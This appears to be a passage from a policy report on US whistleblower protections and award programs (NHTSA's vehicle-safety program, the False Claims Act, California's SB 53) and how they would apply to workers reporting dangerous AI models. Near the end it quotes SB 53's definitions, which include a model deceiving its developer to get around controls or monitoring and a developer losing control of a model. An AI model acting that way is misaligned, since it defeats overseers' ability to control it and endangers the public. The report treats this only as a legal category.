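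The information must also be original. It has to come from the worker's own knowledge or analysis, NHTSA must not already have it from someone else, and it cannot come entirely from news reports or public proceedings unless the worker was a source for them. If an engineer notices a pattern in warranty claims, her analysis could count as original even if colleagues had seen the same claims.

If the information leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions, NHTSA may pay the whistleblower between 10 and 30 percent of the money the government collects. For an award to cover the $925,000 that the engineer in the earlier example lost after her dismissal, the government would need to collect about $3.1 million at the 30 percent rate, or $9.25 million at 10 percent. The SEC must pay a whistleblower who meets its conditions, but NHTSA can decide to pay nothing. The worker has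 30 days to appeal that decision to a federal court. The act also bars an award to anyone whose information rests on facts that another whistleblower submitted earlier, even if the later whistleblower has better evidence.

NHTSA must not reveal anything that could reasonably be expected to identify a whistleblower unless she consents in writing, the government must disclose the information to a defendant in a public proceeding, or NHTSA gets the same information elsewhere and has authority to release it. NHTSA can share her report with the Justice Department and other federal agencies, which must also keep it confidential.

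Unlike the SEC's program, the act generally expects a worker to report internally first. If her company has a reporting system that protects employees from retaliation, she must use it or lose the award, unless one of these applies:

- She reasonably believed that an internal report would lead to retaliation.
- She reasonably believed that the company already knew about the problem, or that someone had reported it or was investigating it.
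- NHTSA has good cause to waive the requirement.

These exceptions are broad enough that the rule should rarely keep an honest worker from an award. A safety tester, for example, will often be able to show that her managers had seen the results. Wilson, Hodgkins and colleagues (2024), in *NHTSA Publishes Whistleblower Program Final Rule*, point out that the final rule also does not exclude directors, officers, or audit and compliance staff from awards.

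### Protection against dismissal

A separate provision, section 30171, protects employees' jobs. Congress passed it in 2012, three years before it created the award. It bars manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealerships from punishing an employee for giving information about a defect or violation to her employer or to the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes NHTSA. It also protects an employee who refuses to take part in something she reasonably believes violates vehicle safety law.

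Unlike Dodd-Frank, the U.S. Code's *Protection of employees providing motor vehicle safety information* protects an engineer who tells only her manager. It also covers a report of a defect when she does not suspect her company of breaking any law, which California's section 1102.5 does not.

A worker who faces retaliation can complain to the Labor Department much as she would under Sarbanes-Oxley. The 180-day filing deadline, contributing-factor test and main remedies are the same, but she must wait 210 days instead of 180 before she can move an undecided case to federal court. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, the retaliation provision does not ban forced arbitration. It also does not cover reports to journalists or Congress.

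Section 30171 also protects only employees, although contractors can earn awards. A freelance tester could receive millions of dollars for a report but have no claim under section 30171 if the manufacturer canceled her contract for making it. AI companies use many outside testers, so a law that copied both the protection and award provisions would have the same gap.

### The Hyundai and Kia engines

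Kim Gwang-ho had been an engineer at Hyundai for 26 years when he flew from South Korea to Washington in 2016 to report the company to NHTSA. His main concern was the Theta II, an engine in Hyundai and Kia cars that could seize while someone was driving. According to *Blowing the whistle in South Korea* (Jin, 2017), he relied on an internal report that Hyundai's quality strategy team had written for management, and told NHTSA that the company was doing too little about a fault that made crashes more likely. He handed over 250 pages of documents on the engine and nine other alleged defects, the Taipei Times (2017) reports. Hyundai denied his allegations and said its recall decisions complied with global regulations.

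Hyundai fired him that November for allegedly leaking trade secrets to the media. It also accused him of breach of trust and obtained an injunction to stop him from posting documents. The police investigated him. South Korea's Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission ruled that he should get his job back. He returned in April 2017 and resigned about a month later, and Hyundai agreed to end its legal action. "I will be the first and last whistleblower in South Korea's auto industry," he said, according to The Truth About Cars' *Company Whistleblower Behind Latest Recall of 240,000 Hyundai, Kia Vehicles* (2017).

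That same month, his reports led the South Korean government to order Hyundai and Kia to recall 240,000 vehicles over defects he had identified. The companies had resisted a request to recall the vehicles voluntarily, and the order was the first compulsory recall for either, according to Reuters' *Hyundai and Kia Will Recall 240,000 Vehicles After Whistleblower Complaint* (2017). In the United States, they had recalled more than a million additional cars with the engine that spring.

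NHTSA took until November 2020 to settle with the companies. It concluded that they had been too slow to recall more than 1.6 million vehicles and had given it inaccurate information about the defects. The penalties came to $210 million, but the companies paid only $81 million in cash. They also had to spend $56 million on safety improvements, and Krisher's *Whistleblower gets $24M in Hyundai-Kia engine recall case* counts both amounts in its total of $137 million. The remaining $73 million was deferred and would be due only if the companies broke the terms of the settlement.

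In November 2021, NHTSA awarded Kim Gwang-ho $24.3 million, the maximum 30 percent of the cash portion of the penalties. Thirty percent of the full $210 million would have been $63 million. The award came five years after his trip to Washington, and he had gone without his Hyundai salary for most of that time.

NHTSA had fined the companies for their slow recalls and inaccurate reports, not for making a bad engine. If Hyundai had responded to his warning with a prompt recall and accurate reports, drivers would have been safer, but there would have been no fine and so no award. The program pays well when a company hides a defect, but an engineer who persuades her company or NHTSA to act quickly gets nothing. This may be acceptable, since an engineer whose company listens is less likely to lose her job, but it makes the size of an award a poor measure of how much harm a report prevented.

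### Nine years to write the rules

Congress gave the Transportation Department 18 months, until June 2017, to write rules for the program. NHTSA proposed them in April 2023 and adopted them without substantive changes on December 17, 2024, nine years after the act, according to Morgan Lewis' *NHTSA Promulgates Final Rule on Whistleblower Program* (2025). The new administration then delayed enforcing the rule until March 20, 2025, while its appointees reviewed it, according to Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA Adopts Final Rule to Formalize its Whistleblower Program* (2025).

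The act let NHTSA make awards before the rule was final, which is how the Hyundai engineer got his. But until then, a lawyer could not tell a client exactly how to submit information or apply for an award. His award appears to be the only one on NHTSA's public list, and one payment in more than a decade is weak evidence that the rewards bring people forward. NHTSA may have received useful tips that led to recalls without large fines, but those would not appear on the list.

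NHTSA also has fewer people to follow up on tips. It began 2025 with about 800 employees and lost roughly a quarter of them in the first half of the year, mostly through the federal government's resignation offers. Layoffs in February included staff in its small office for automated vehicles. In 2023, even before the cuts, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that NHTSA's defect investigators often missed their own deadlines.

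### A Tesla manager's lawsuit

NHTSA already applies vehicle law to software. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because their driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, could break traffic laws, and fixed them with a software update sent over the internet. In a December 2025 letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2025) demanded information for a newer investigation into whether the system responds properly to traffic signals, signs and lane markings.

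Javier Medrano managed Tesla's test operators in Houston, who sat in its self-driving cars and took over when the software failed. Tesla dismissed him on May 1, 2025. In a federal lawsuit that became public in July 2026, he says he was responsible for 38 operators around the clock. But Engadget's *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'* reports his claim that the director of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance program, had set a baseline of 15 per manager. He says that when he raised his workload with the director, the director replied, "I don't get the impression you're drowning."

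At 2:05 a.m. on March 30, 2025, one of the test cars was in a collision. BGR's *New Lawsuit From Tesla Manager Calls Self-Driving EVs 'Rolling Hazards'* (2026) reports that another vehicle sideswiped it, while Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing* reports that it hit a member of the public. Medrano took the operator's emergency call but says he was so exhausted that he was effectively asleep. He says that he laughed and gave her unsafe guidance, and that she stayed at the scene for an hour. He later emailed Tesla's human resources about an "extreme motor vehicle local safety oversight hazard," according to CleanTechnica's *Fired Tesla Robotaxi Supervisor Files Suit In Houston* (2026).

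Medrano alleges unlawful retaliation and wants his job back, lost pay and damages. He also wants compensation for a stock award that was due to vest days after his dismissal. He is representing himself, and Tesla has not responded publicly. The court scheduled a pretrial conference for November 19, 2026, and news outlets had reported no ruling by early December.

Press accounts do not name the statutes he relies on. Section 30171 seems the natural choice, particularly in Texas, where state law protects only workers who refuse to commit a crime. To use it, he had to complain to the Labor Department by October 28, 2025, and then generally wait 210 days before suing. A suit in the summer of 2026 fits that timetable, but the reports do not mention a Labor Department complaint. If he never filed one, a court would probably dismiss a Section 30171 claim without considering whether Houston's roads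 were safe.

He would also have to connect his warnings to a vehicle defect or a violation. Tesla could argue that a shortage of managers is a staffing problem and that nothing was wrong with the cars. Medrano could answer that a self-driving car under test is safe only with adequate human supervision, but that argument stretches a law Congress wrote with ignition switches and airbags in mind. An AI worker who reported that three people were doing the safety work of 30 could have the same difficulty under a similar law, because the report would describe how the company operates rather than a fault in its product, such as a model that gives instructions for making a weapon.

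Tesla could cite the emergency call as an obvious reason for the dismissal, but under section 30171 it would have to prove that it would have fired him for the call alone. According to Electrek, he claims that Tesla then promoted one of his subordinates and brought in two more team leads from Dallas. If that is true, it supports his complaint about staffing more than it shows why Tesla fired him.

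### What AI lacks

Vehicle law has a defect standard, but no federal statute specifies when a general-purpose AI model is defective. People broadly agree on what a car should do, and investigators can count how often it fails, but competent people disagree about how much harmful output from a model is too much. The approach in the 1975 ruling on GM's wheels would be useful here, because a regulator would not have to explain why a model fails, which developers often cannot do themselves. But counting failures in ordinary use is a bad way to find a danger that might cause a catastrophe the first time it occurs. To catch such a danger, a regulator would have to act on test results.

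No federal agency can order an AI company to withdraw a general-purpose model because it is unsafe. If the company runs the model on its own servers, such an order could work faster than a vehicle recall, because the company could switch the model off without waiting for owners to visit a dealer. The order would do much less about a model that people have already downloaded.

AI companies also don't face fines large enough to fund comparable awards. Hyundai and Kia broke specific duties to recall cars promptly and report accurately, and their penalties were large enough to fund a large award to one engineer. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Thirty percent of that is $300,000, less than a third of what the engineer in the example lost, and a single $1 million fine would not exceed NHTSA's threshold for an award.

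Congress could copy the protection against retaliation on its own, as it protected auto workers in 2012 before it offered them money. An AI engineer could then warn her manager about a dangerous model without having to find a law the company had broken. If the manager ignored her, she would still need an agency with the expertise to test the model and the power to stop its release.

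## False claims and pharmaceuticals: rewards for reporting fraud on the government

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company on the government's behalf, in a case called a qui tam suit, and keep a share of the money if she wins. A whistleblower can therefore go to court herself, whereas the SEC and NHTSA decide whether to act on the reports they receive. Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 because contractors were cheating the Union Army, and greatly strengthened it in 1986. Drug companies have paid some of the largest sums under it. More recently, whistleblowers have used it against companies that sold insecure software to the government.

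### How a qui tam suit works

The act applies to anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money or causes someone else to make one. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company cannot protect itself by not reading its own test results. The falsehood must also be material, meaning it could influence the government's decision to pay.

The whistleblower, known as the relator, files her complaint under seal, which hides it from the public and the company, and gives her evidence to the Justice Department. The government then has 60 days to investigate and decide whether to join the suit, as Willett (2026) explains in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, an opinion for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. A judge can extend the 60 days for good cause, and extensions often last years. Still, the government eventually has to give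 the whistleblower an answer, which neither the SEC nor the FTC has to do.

What she can earn depends on that answer:

- If the government joins, it takes over the main responsibility for the case, and she usually receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery.
- If it declines, she can continue alone and usually receives 25 to 30 percent.
- If it decides to end the case, it can have the suit dismissed over her objection after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and she receives nothing.

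Under the act, a losing company owes three times the government's losses plus a penalty for each false claim, which in 2025 ranged from about $14,000 to $28,600. If a contractor sent 100 false invoices and overcharged an agency by $5 million, it would owe $15 million in damages and at least $1.4 million in penalties. From that $16.4 million, the whistleblower would get roughly $2.5 million to $4.1 million if the government had joined her case, or $4.1 million to $4.9 million if she had won without it. The company would also have to pay her legal fees. Most successful cases settle for less than triple damages.

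Only the first person to file can bring a suit over a particular fraud. Because the suits are sealed, an engineer who spends a year gathering evidence may learn only afterward that a colleague filed first. The seal also keeps her from telling anyone about her suit. It does not formally cover the underlying facts, but a careful lawyer will advise her to stay silent about those too, and customers may go on using the product in the meantime.

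The act offers workers some protection against exit agreements like OpenAI's. Courts have often refused to let a general release block a qui tam suit if the worker signed it before the government knew about the fraud, because otherwise a company could buy the silence of the one person able to report it. If the government already knew, courts have tended to enforce the release.

The government has broad power to dismiss whistleblower suits. The Supreme Court held in *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023) that judges should grant a dismissal if the government offers a reasonable argument that the burdens of the case outweigh its benefits, even if the whistleblower has a credible answer. The trial judge's order in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Truncale, 2024), the case that Willett later reviewed, lists examples. In one, an appeals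 court let the government end a suit that had merit because the litigation was harming the citrus industry. In another, a judge in Idaho dismissed a suit against the nuclear-reactor company TerraPower, partly because the government feared damage to future partnerships with private companies. For the same reason, the government might seek to dismiss a suit against an AI company that works closely with federal agencies.

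### Record totals and unpaid judgments

Settlements and judgments under the act exceeded $6.8 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the highest annual total ever, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Qui tam suits accounted for more than $5.3 billion of this, and health care cases for more than $5.7 billion. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 suits, about a third more than the previous record of 980, set a year earlier.

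The government has not collected all of that money. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes judgments on appeal, among them $1.6 billion against Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary. The total also includes $948.8 million against the pharmacy company Omnicare. Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit, CVS Take Aim at Big False Claims Act Judgments* reports that Omnicare's parent, CVS, is challenging that judgment. These two judgments make up more than a third of the record total. Whistleblowers received less money that year despite the higher total, according to the National Law Review's *Government False Claims Recoveries Reach Record High, But Relators See Less Money* (2026).

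### *Zafirov* and the Constitution

Companies have recently argued that qui tam suits are unconstitutional. Clarissa Zafirov, a Florida doctor, sued her employer and several related companies in 2019, alleging that they had sent false diagnosis codes to Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, to be paid more. The government declined to join. In September 2024, a federal district judge dismissed the suit, ruling that a relator is an officer of the United States and must be appointed by the president or another official named in the Constitution's Appointments Clause. Zafirov had in effect appointed herself by filing a complaint. No other decision had held the qui tam provisions unconstitutional.

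On September 1, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, unanimously rejected that reasoning. An officer must hold a continuing position, and the court found that a relator does not. Her role ends with her case, she receives no salary, only a single payment if she wins, and nobody can succeed her. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) notes that this finding let the court avoid deciding whether relators exercise significant government authority, the other part of the test for an officer.

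The Eleventh Circuit entered its judgment in *Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026) the same day and sent the case back to the district judge. She must now consider whether qui tam suits give private people executive power that the Constitution reserves to the president, and whether the president keeps enough control over the suits. According to *Tick Tock* (Sievert, Harris and colleagues, 2026), the defendants had until October 16 to seek a rehearing and until November 30 to petition the Supreme Court. By early December there were no reports that they had done either.

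The Supreme Court left the question undecided in May 2026 when it declined to hear Eli Lilly's appeal in another drug-pricing case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had urged the Court to take the case and strike down the provisions (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. ex rel. Streck v. Eli Lilly & Co*). Three justices, Clarence Thomas, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett, have expressed doubts about qui tam suits, so the Court may well take a later case. A similar challenge is pending in the Fifth Circuit, and another is on hold in the Third Circuit while the parties try mediation.

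Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* quotes the defendants calling relators "self-appointed, unaccountable bounty hunters." The government's power to dismiss relators' suits is probably the best answer to that charge. This is slightly awkward for whistleblowers, because the power that helps defend the qui tam system is also the biggest threat to an individual suit. If the Supreme Court struck down qui tam suits, the Justice Department could still bring false-claims cases itself, and the act's separate ban on retaliation might survive.

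### How a drug company makes a false claim

Pharmacies, rather than drug companies, usually bill Medicare or Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, for each prescription. The pharmacy usually doesn't know that anything is wrong with the claim, but the drug company can still be liable because it caused the pharmacy to make it.

The government pays for a drug on the understanding that it has been approved and is what the label describes, so a manufacturer that fakes its quality tests may cause a false claim each time a public program pays for the drug. Courts disagree about suits over lies told to win approval. In 2016, one federal appeals court held that a suit of this kind fails if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned of the alleged lie and left its approval in place. In 2017, another allowed a suit over the source of ingredients in HIV drugs.

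Unlawful promotion of a drug can also lead to false claims. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for any use they think suitable, but the FDA restricts off-label marketing, in which a company promotes a drug outside its approved terms. Public programs generally pay only for uses that the FDA has approved or that recognized reference works support. If a sales representative persuades a doctor to prescribe a drug for some other use, the resulting bill can be a false claim. A federal judge accepted this theory in 2001 in a suit over Neurontin, an epilepsy drug, and the manufacturer settled in 2004 for $430 million.

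Jessica Penelow and Christine Brancaccio, former sales representatives for Janssen, used the theory in a 2012 suit. They alleged that Janssen had trained its staff to play down the effect of one HIV drug, Prezista, on cholesterol, and to promote another, Intelence, for once-daily use although the FDA had approved it for twice-daily use. The government declined to join the suit, and they continued without it. In June 2024, a New Jersey jury found that the marketing had caused 159,574 false claims and $120 million in losses.

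The judge tripled the damages to $360 million and added penalties of $8,000 per claim, which totaled nearly $1.28 billion. Penalties made up more than three quarters of the $1.64 billion judgment. The whistleblowers' share would be between about $410 million and $490 million. Steptoe's *False Claims Act Year in Review* calls the case the largest health care payout in the act's history, but Janssen has appealed and the government has not received any money yet.

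Penelow and Brancaccio had sued on the government's behalf, but in August 2025 the Justice Department told the Third Circuit that the trial judge had made several legal errors and that the verdict should be reexamined, according to Law360's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC, et al*. The appeals court heard arguments in March 2026 and then sent the parties to a mediator. The two women have now been waiting 14 years. The department's objections may be sound, but a whistleblower who is told she can proceed alone should not assume that the government won't later oppose her.

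### Dinesh Thakur and Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug company, sold cheap generic medicines in the United States and many other countries. Dinesh Thakur, an engineer, managed the company's research information. In August 2004, after inspectors had found problems with tests of Ranbaxy's HIV medicines, Thakur's boss told him to check the data behind its drug applications. Thakur concluded that the company had invented or altered test results for drugs in dozens of countries. His boss took the findings to senior directors and soon resigned. Thakur resigned in April 2005.

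That August he began writing to the FDA under an assumed name. The agency inspected a Ranbaxy factory in February 2006, and in September 2008 it blocked imports of more than 30 of the company's generic drugs from two plants. Thakur had filed a qui tam suit in 2007, which stayed sealed for six years.

In May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, including selling adulterated drugs and making false statements to the FDA. Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million:

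| Part of the settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine and forfeiture | $150 million |
| Civil payment to the federal government | about $232 million |
| Civil payment to the states | about $118 million |

Thakur received about $48.6 million, or 21 percent of the federal civil payment, which is within the range for suits the government joins. Prosecutors charged no executives.

The case is the best evidence here that a money-based law can help with a dangerous product, but the FDA was responsible for much of the result. It could send inspectors to the factory and stop shipments, and it did both before anyone had paid a penalty. Even so, three years passed between Thakur's first message and the import ban. Thakur also had to give up his job before he reported, and he waited almost eight years for an award he could not have counted on.

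### Protection for workers who report to the FDA

The False Claims Act has its own ban on retaliation, 31 U.S.C. 3730(h). It entitles a worker who suffers retaliation to reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. She has three years to sue and can go directly to federal court without filing with OSHA. The section protects contractors and agents as well as employees, so it is broader than the vehicle-safety law. It also covers "other efforts to stop" violations of the act, so she does not have to file a qui tam suit to be protected. But several appeals courts apply the stricter but-for test to these retaliation claims.

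Brook Jackson's case shows how narrow this protection can be. In September 2020 Ventavia, a company running three test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial, hired Jackson as a regional director. Over about two and a half weeks, she told her supervisors almost daily about what she considered serious problems, including falsified data, ineligible participants and poor monitoring of patients after injections. On September 25 she called the FDA's hotline. Ventavia fired her the same day, saying she was "not a good fit."

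Judge Truncale dismissed Jackson's retaliation claim because she had complained about patient safety and breaches of the trial's rules, but had not told Ventavia or the FDA that anyone was defrauding the government. She argued that these problems amounted to fraud because the government had agreed to buy the vaccine only if the FDA authorized it. Truncale found that she had not alleged making this connection in her complaints at the time, and had not shown that Ventavia knew about any protected activity. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on November 13, 2026. Reiss (2026), in *Brook Jackson COVID vaccine trial fraud claim dismissal upheld*, attributes that result to the same two reasons.

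Jackson also lost her main suit, because the government intervened to end it. The government doubted her case, said the FDA had known of her allegations before authorizing the vaccine, and objected to spending money on a suit at odds with its public-health policy. These are reasonable grounds for ending a fraud suit over three sites in a trial that used more than 160. They are much less relevant to whether a company should be free to fire someone for calling the FDA, and the courts never decided why Ventavia fired her.

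A food worker in Jackson's position would have had a better claim. Congress passed the Food Safety Modernization Act after a series of deadly outbreaks, and it became law in January 2011. Section 402 protects employees who report violations of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to their employer, the federal government or a state attorney general. It uses the contributing-factor test and gives employees 180 days to complain to OSHA. But it covers only employees of companies that make, process, pack, transport, distribute, receive, hold or import food, so a worker at a pill factory who reports violations of the same act does not have this protection.

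No equivalent statute covers drug-company workers in general, so they rely on laws written for other purposes. Sarbanes-Oxley can help at a public company if the report concerns a kind of fraud the law lists. New Jersey, where many drug companies operate, protects employees who object to practices they reasonably believe violate the law or a clear public policy on health or safety. New York's section 740 covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health.

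Another federal statute, 41 U.S.C. 4712, protects employees of government contractors and grant recipients who report a violation of law related to a federal contract or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety." Protection depends on who receives the report. The statute lists members of Congress, inspectors general, officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement, and managers at the company who are responsible for investigating misconduct. An FDA hotline does not clearly fit this list, so a pharmaceutical worker would be safer also sending her report to an inspector general.

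### What 26 whistleblowers went through

Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed whistleblowers from 17 federal qui tam cases against drug manufacturers settled between January 2001 and March 2009. Of the 42 whistleblowers they identified, 26 took part, and 22 of those had worked for the company they sued.

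Of those 22 insiders, 18 had first tried to fix the problem internally by talking to superiors, filing a complaint or both. Only six of the 26 had set out to file a qui tam suit. Others learned about the act after going to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work. All 26 said that the reward had not motivated them. People tend to give flattering accounts of their own motives, but the reward is unlikely to have motivated those who went to a lawyer before they had heard of it.

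Eighteen insiders said their companies pressured them after they complained. At least eight described the financial effects as devastating, and some could not find work in the industry. Thirteen of the people interviewed reported health problems they connected to stress, and six reported divorce or other serious family trouble. Their awards ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of $3 million. Most still thought the money was small compared with the time they spent and the damage to their careers.

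Kesselheim and his colleagues interviewed only people whose suits had succeeded, not those whose suits had failed, who had reported internally and seen the problem fixed, or who had noticed a fraud and kept quiet. People with failed suits presumably suffered many of the same losses without an award. On the other hand, the people who agreed to an interview may have had more painful stories than the 16 who did not take part. The study cannot show how many employees report internally in general, but it supports the finding from the SEC's program that people who receive awards have usually gone to their managers first.

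### Software with known security flaws

James Glenn worked in Denmark for a company that sold Cisco's products. In 2008 he found weaknesses in Cisco's video surveillance software that could let an intruder take it over, see and alter the footage, and reach other systems on the network. He reported this to Cisco that October, and a few months later his employer let him go, citing cost-cutting. When he saw that Cisco was still selling the software, he went to the authorities, and in 2011 he filed a qui tam suit. Buyers had included the Department of Homeland Security, the Secret Service and parts of the military.

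Cisco published a security warning and fixed the software in 2013. It settled in July 2019 for $8.6 million, to be divided among the federal government, more than a dozen states and Glenn, who received more than $1 million. Cisco said it had found no evidence that anyone had broken into a customer's system. Glenn's lawyers described the case as the first payout under the act over a failure to meet cybersecurity standards.

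The government had paid for secure software and received something less valuable, so it did not have to prove that an intruder had used the flaws. The false claim occurs when the government pays, which helps an engineer who wants to report a danger before it hurts anyone.

In October 2021 the Justice Department announced an initiative to use the act against contractors that misrepresent their security. Settlements since then have been about the same size as Cisco's:

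| Company | Year | What the whistleblower's suit concerned | Settlement | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | Security rules in military and space contracts | $9 million | $2.61 million |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025 | Security of a system used for defense work | $8.4 million | $1.5 million |
| Illumina | 2025 | Software weaknesses in genetic sequencing machines | $9.8 million | $1.9 million |

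Insiders with technical jobs brought all three cases. Aerojet's former head of cybersecurity pursued his case without the government and settled on the second day of trial. He received 29 percent of the settlement, compared with roughly 18 or 19 percent for the whistleblowers in the other two cases. If a lawyer had taken 40 percent of the Raytheon award, the whistleblower would have kept about $907,000, slightly less than the $925,000 that the engineer in the earlier example lost when her company fired her.

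Illumina's case is the closest to a complaint about an unsafe AI product. The government alleged that the company sold machines without an adequate security program and falsely represented that their software met the required standards. It argued that the claims were false whether or not a breach had occurred. Illumina denied the allegations. Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026) lists cyber fraud among the department's current priorities, but the four settlements total less than $36 million, a tiny fraction of what the act recovers from health care.

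### AI sold to agencies

The same reasoning should apply when a company sells AI to the government. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An employee who knew her company had faked a test result required by such a contract could file a qui tam suit.

Suppose an agency pays $50 million for a model after the developer certifies that it refuses nearly all requests for help with weapons. A safety tester knows that it often fails to refuse them. If a court found that the model was worth only $30 million with that fault, the loss would be $20 million, which would be tripled to $60 million in damages. The tester's share would be $9 million to $15 million if the government joined her suit, and $15 million to $18 million if she won without it.

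A whistleblower using the False Claims Act would first have to find a false statement. The act enforces a company's promises to the government, and safety may be a small part of those. An executive order of July 2025, for instance, told agencies to require that the language models they buy be truthful and ideologically neutral. A developer could therefore face a claim for lying about the neutrality of a fairly harmless model, but might not face one over a dangerous model if it had made no promises about weapons.

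The falsehood must also have mattered to the buyer. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that if the government regularly pays in full despite knowing that a company has broken a requirement, that is strong evidence the requirement was not material. AI developers often publish their models' known weaknesses. An agency that buys a model after reading about a weakness would struggle to show that it was deceived, even if the tester is right that nobody should be using the model.

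Low prices also limit recoveries. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to provide ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each for a year. If the company had lied to get that deal, triple damages would be $3 per agency, so any meaningful recovery would have to come from penalties. At about $28,600 per claim, the penalties for even 100 claims would total less than $3 million.

Section 4712 and a similar law for defense contractors may do more to help workers at an AI company with federal contracts. Both protect reports of a substantial and specific danger, and their wording does not require the danger to involve fraud. A tester could report an unsafe model to an inspector general or a member of Congress without calculating what the government had lost. Her employer might argue that the danger must relate to its federal work, which would matter if she was testing a consumer product. Neither law requires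 whoever receives the report to do anything about the model.

### No payment, no claim

The False Claims Act reaches only false statements connected to government money. The Supreme Court has read that connection fairly broadly. In *Wisconsin Bell v. United States ex rel. Heath* (2025), it held that requests to a privately run fund that subsidizes internet service for schools and libraries could be claims because the government had supplied some of the fund's money. But a company can sell a dangerous model to businesses, offer it free to the public or post it for anyone to download without requesting any government money.

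Broadening the definition of a claim would not be enough to fix this, because damages under the act are based on what the government overpaid. If a model sold only to private customers helped someone release a pathogen, the deaths would not count as damages. xAI had a Defense Department contract when it dismissed Devin Kim, but his warning that Grok could help people make weapons would support a qui tam suit only if xAI had misled the department about Grok's safeguards to get paid.

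## State AI laws: California's SB 53 and New York's reporting portal

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects some AI workers who report a dangerous model, even if their company has broken no law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York relies on its general whistleblower statute, which protects more people and covers smaller dangers. Since September 2026, its attorney general has also been asking AI workers to report concerns.

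### New duties, and who may report a breach

Most of SB 53 concerns what AI companies must publish. It applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted xAI and OpenAI as the only publicly known frontier developers and OpenAI as the only large one. The list has probably grown since, as other companies have trained bigger models.

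A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. They must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts people in imminent danger, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

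A company that neglects these duties breaks state law, and section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects any employee who reports a breach of state law. This partly closes the gap around company safety policies. If a large frontier developer releases a model in violation of its own framework, the law now protects any employee who reports this to a government agency or to her manager.

The whistleblower chapter, sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, also protects reports of dangers that break no law, but only by employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." Under section 1107.1, as reproduced by FindLaw, the danger to public health or safety must be "specific and substantial" and must result from a catastrophic risk. The chapter applies to all frontier developers, large or not, and to any general-purpose model they build, including models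 too small to trigger the publishing duties.

Who is covered depends on what counts as a critical safety incident. The definitions, also on FindLaw, list four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), and this causes death, injury or property loss.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
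- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

LawAI finds the resulting definition of a covered employee unclear. It could include everyone who works on information security, since they all help prevent the theft of model weights, or only the safety team, or only the team members who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to safety are probably covered, but a court may have to decide, and an engineer considering a report cannot wait for the ruling.

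### More than 50 people, in a single incident

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count toward the billion. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
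- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The act sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability, so a 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths might qualify, while a near certainty of 40 deaths would not.

The single-incident rule excludes harm that accumulates. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told a committee in September 2025 that models had tried to get children to kill themselves, and that this "may or may not fall into the definitions," according to a transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Such deaths almost certainly fall outside the definitions, because they happen one at a time and fit none of the listed kinds. LawAI points out that SB 53's definitions also exclude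 a cyberattack directed by a person, whatever its scale.

The act also makes exceptions for information already publicly accessible in a similar form and for lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that lawful government activity can be deadly, citing the atomic tests in Nevada. Several AI developers sell to the military. A researcher who warned that a lawful military use of her company's model could kill civilians would have to rely on the federal laws that protect employees of government contractors.

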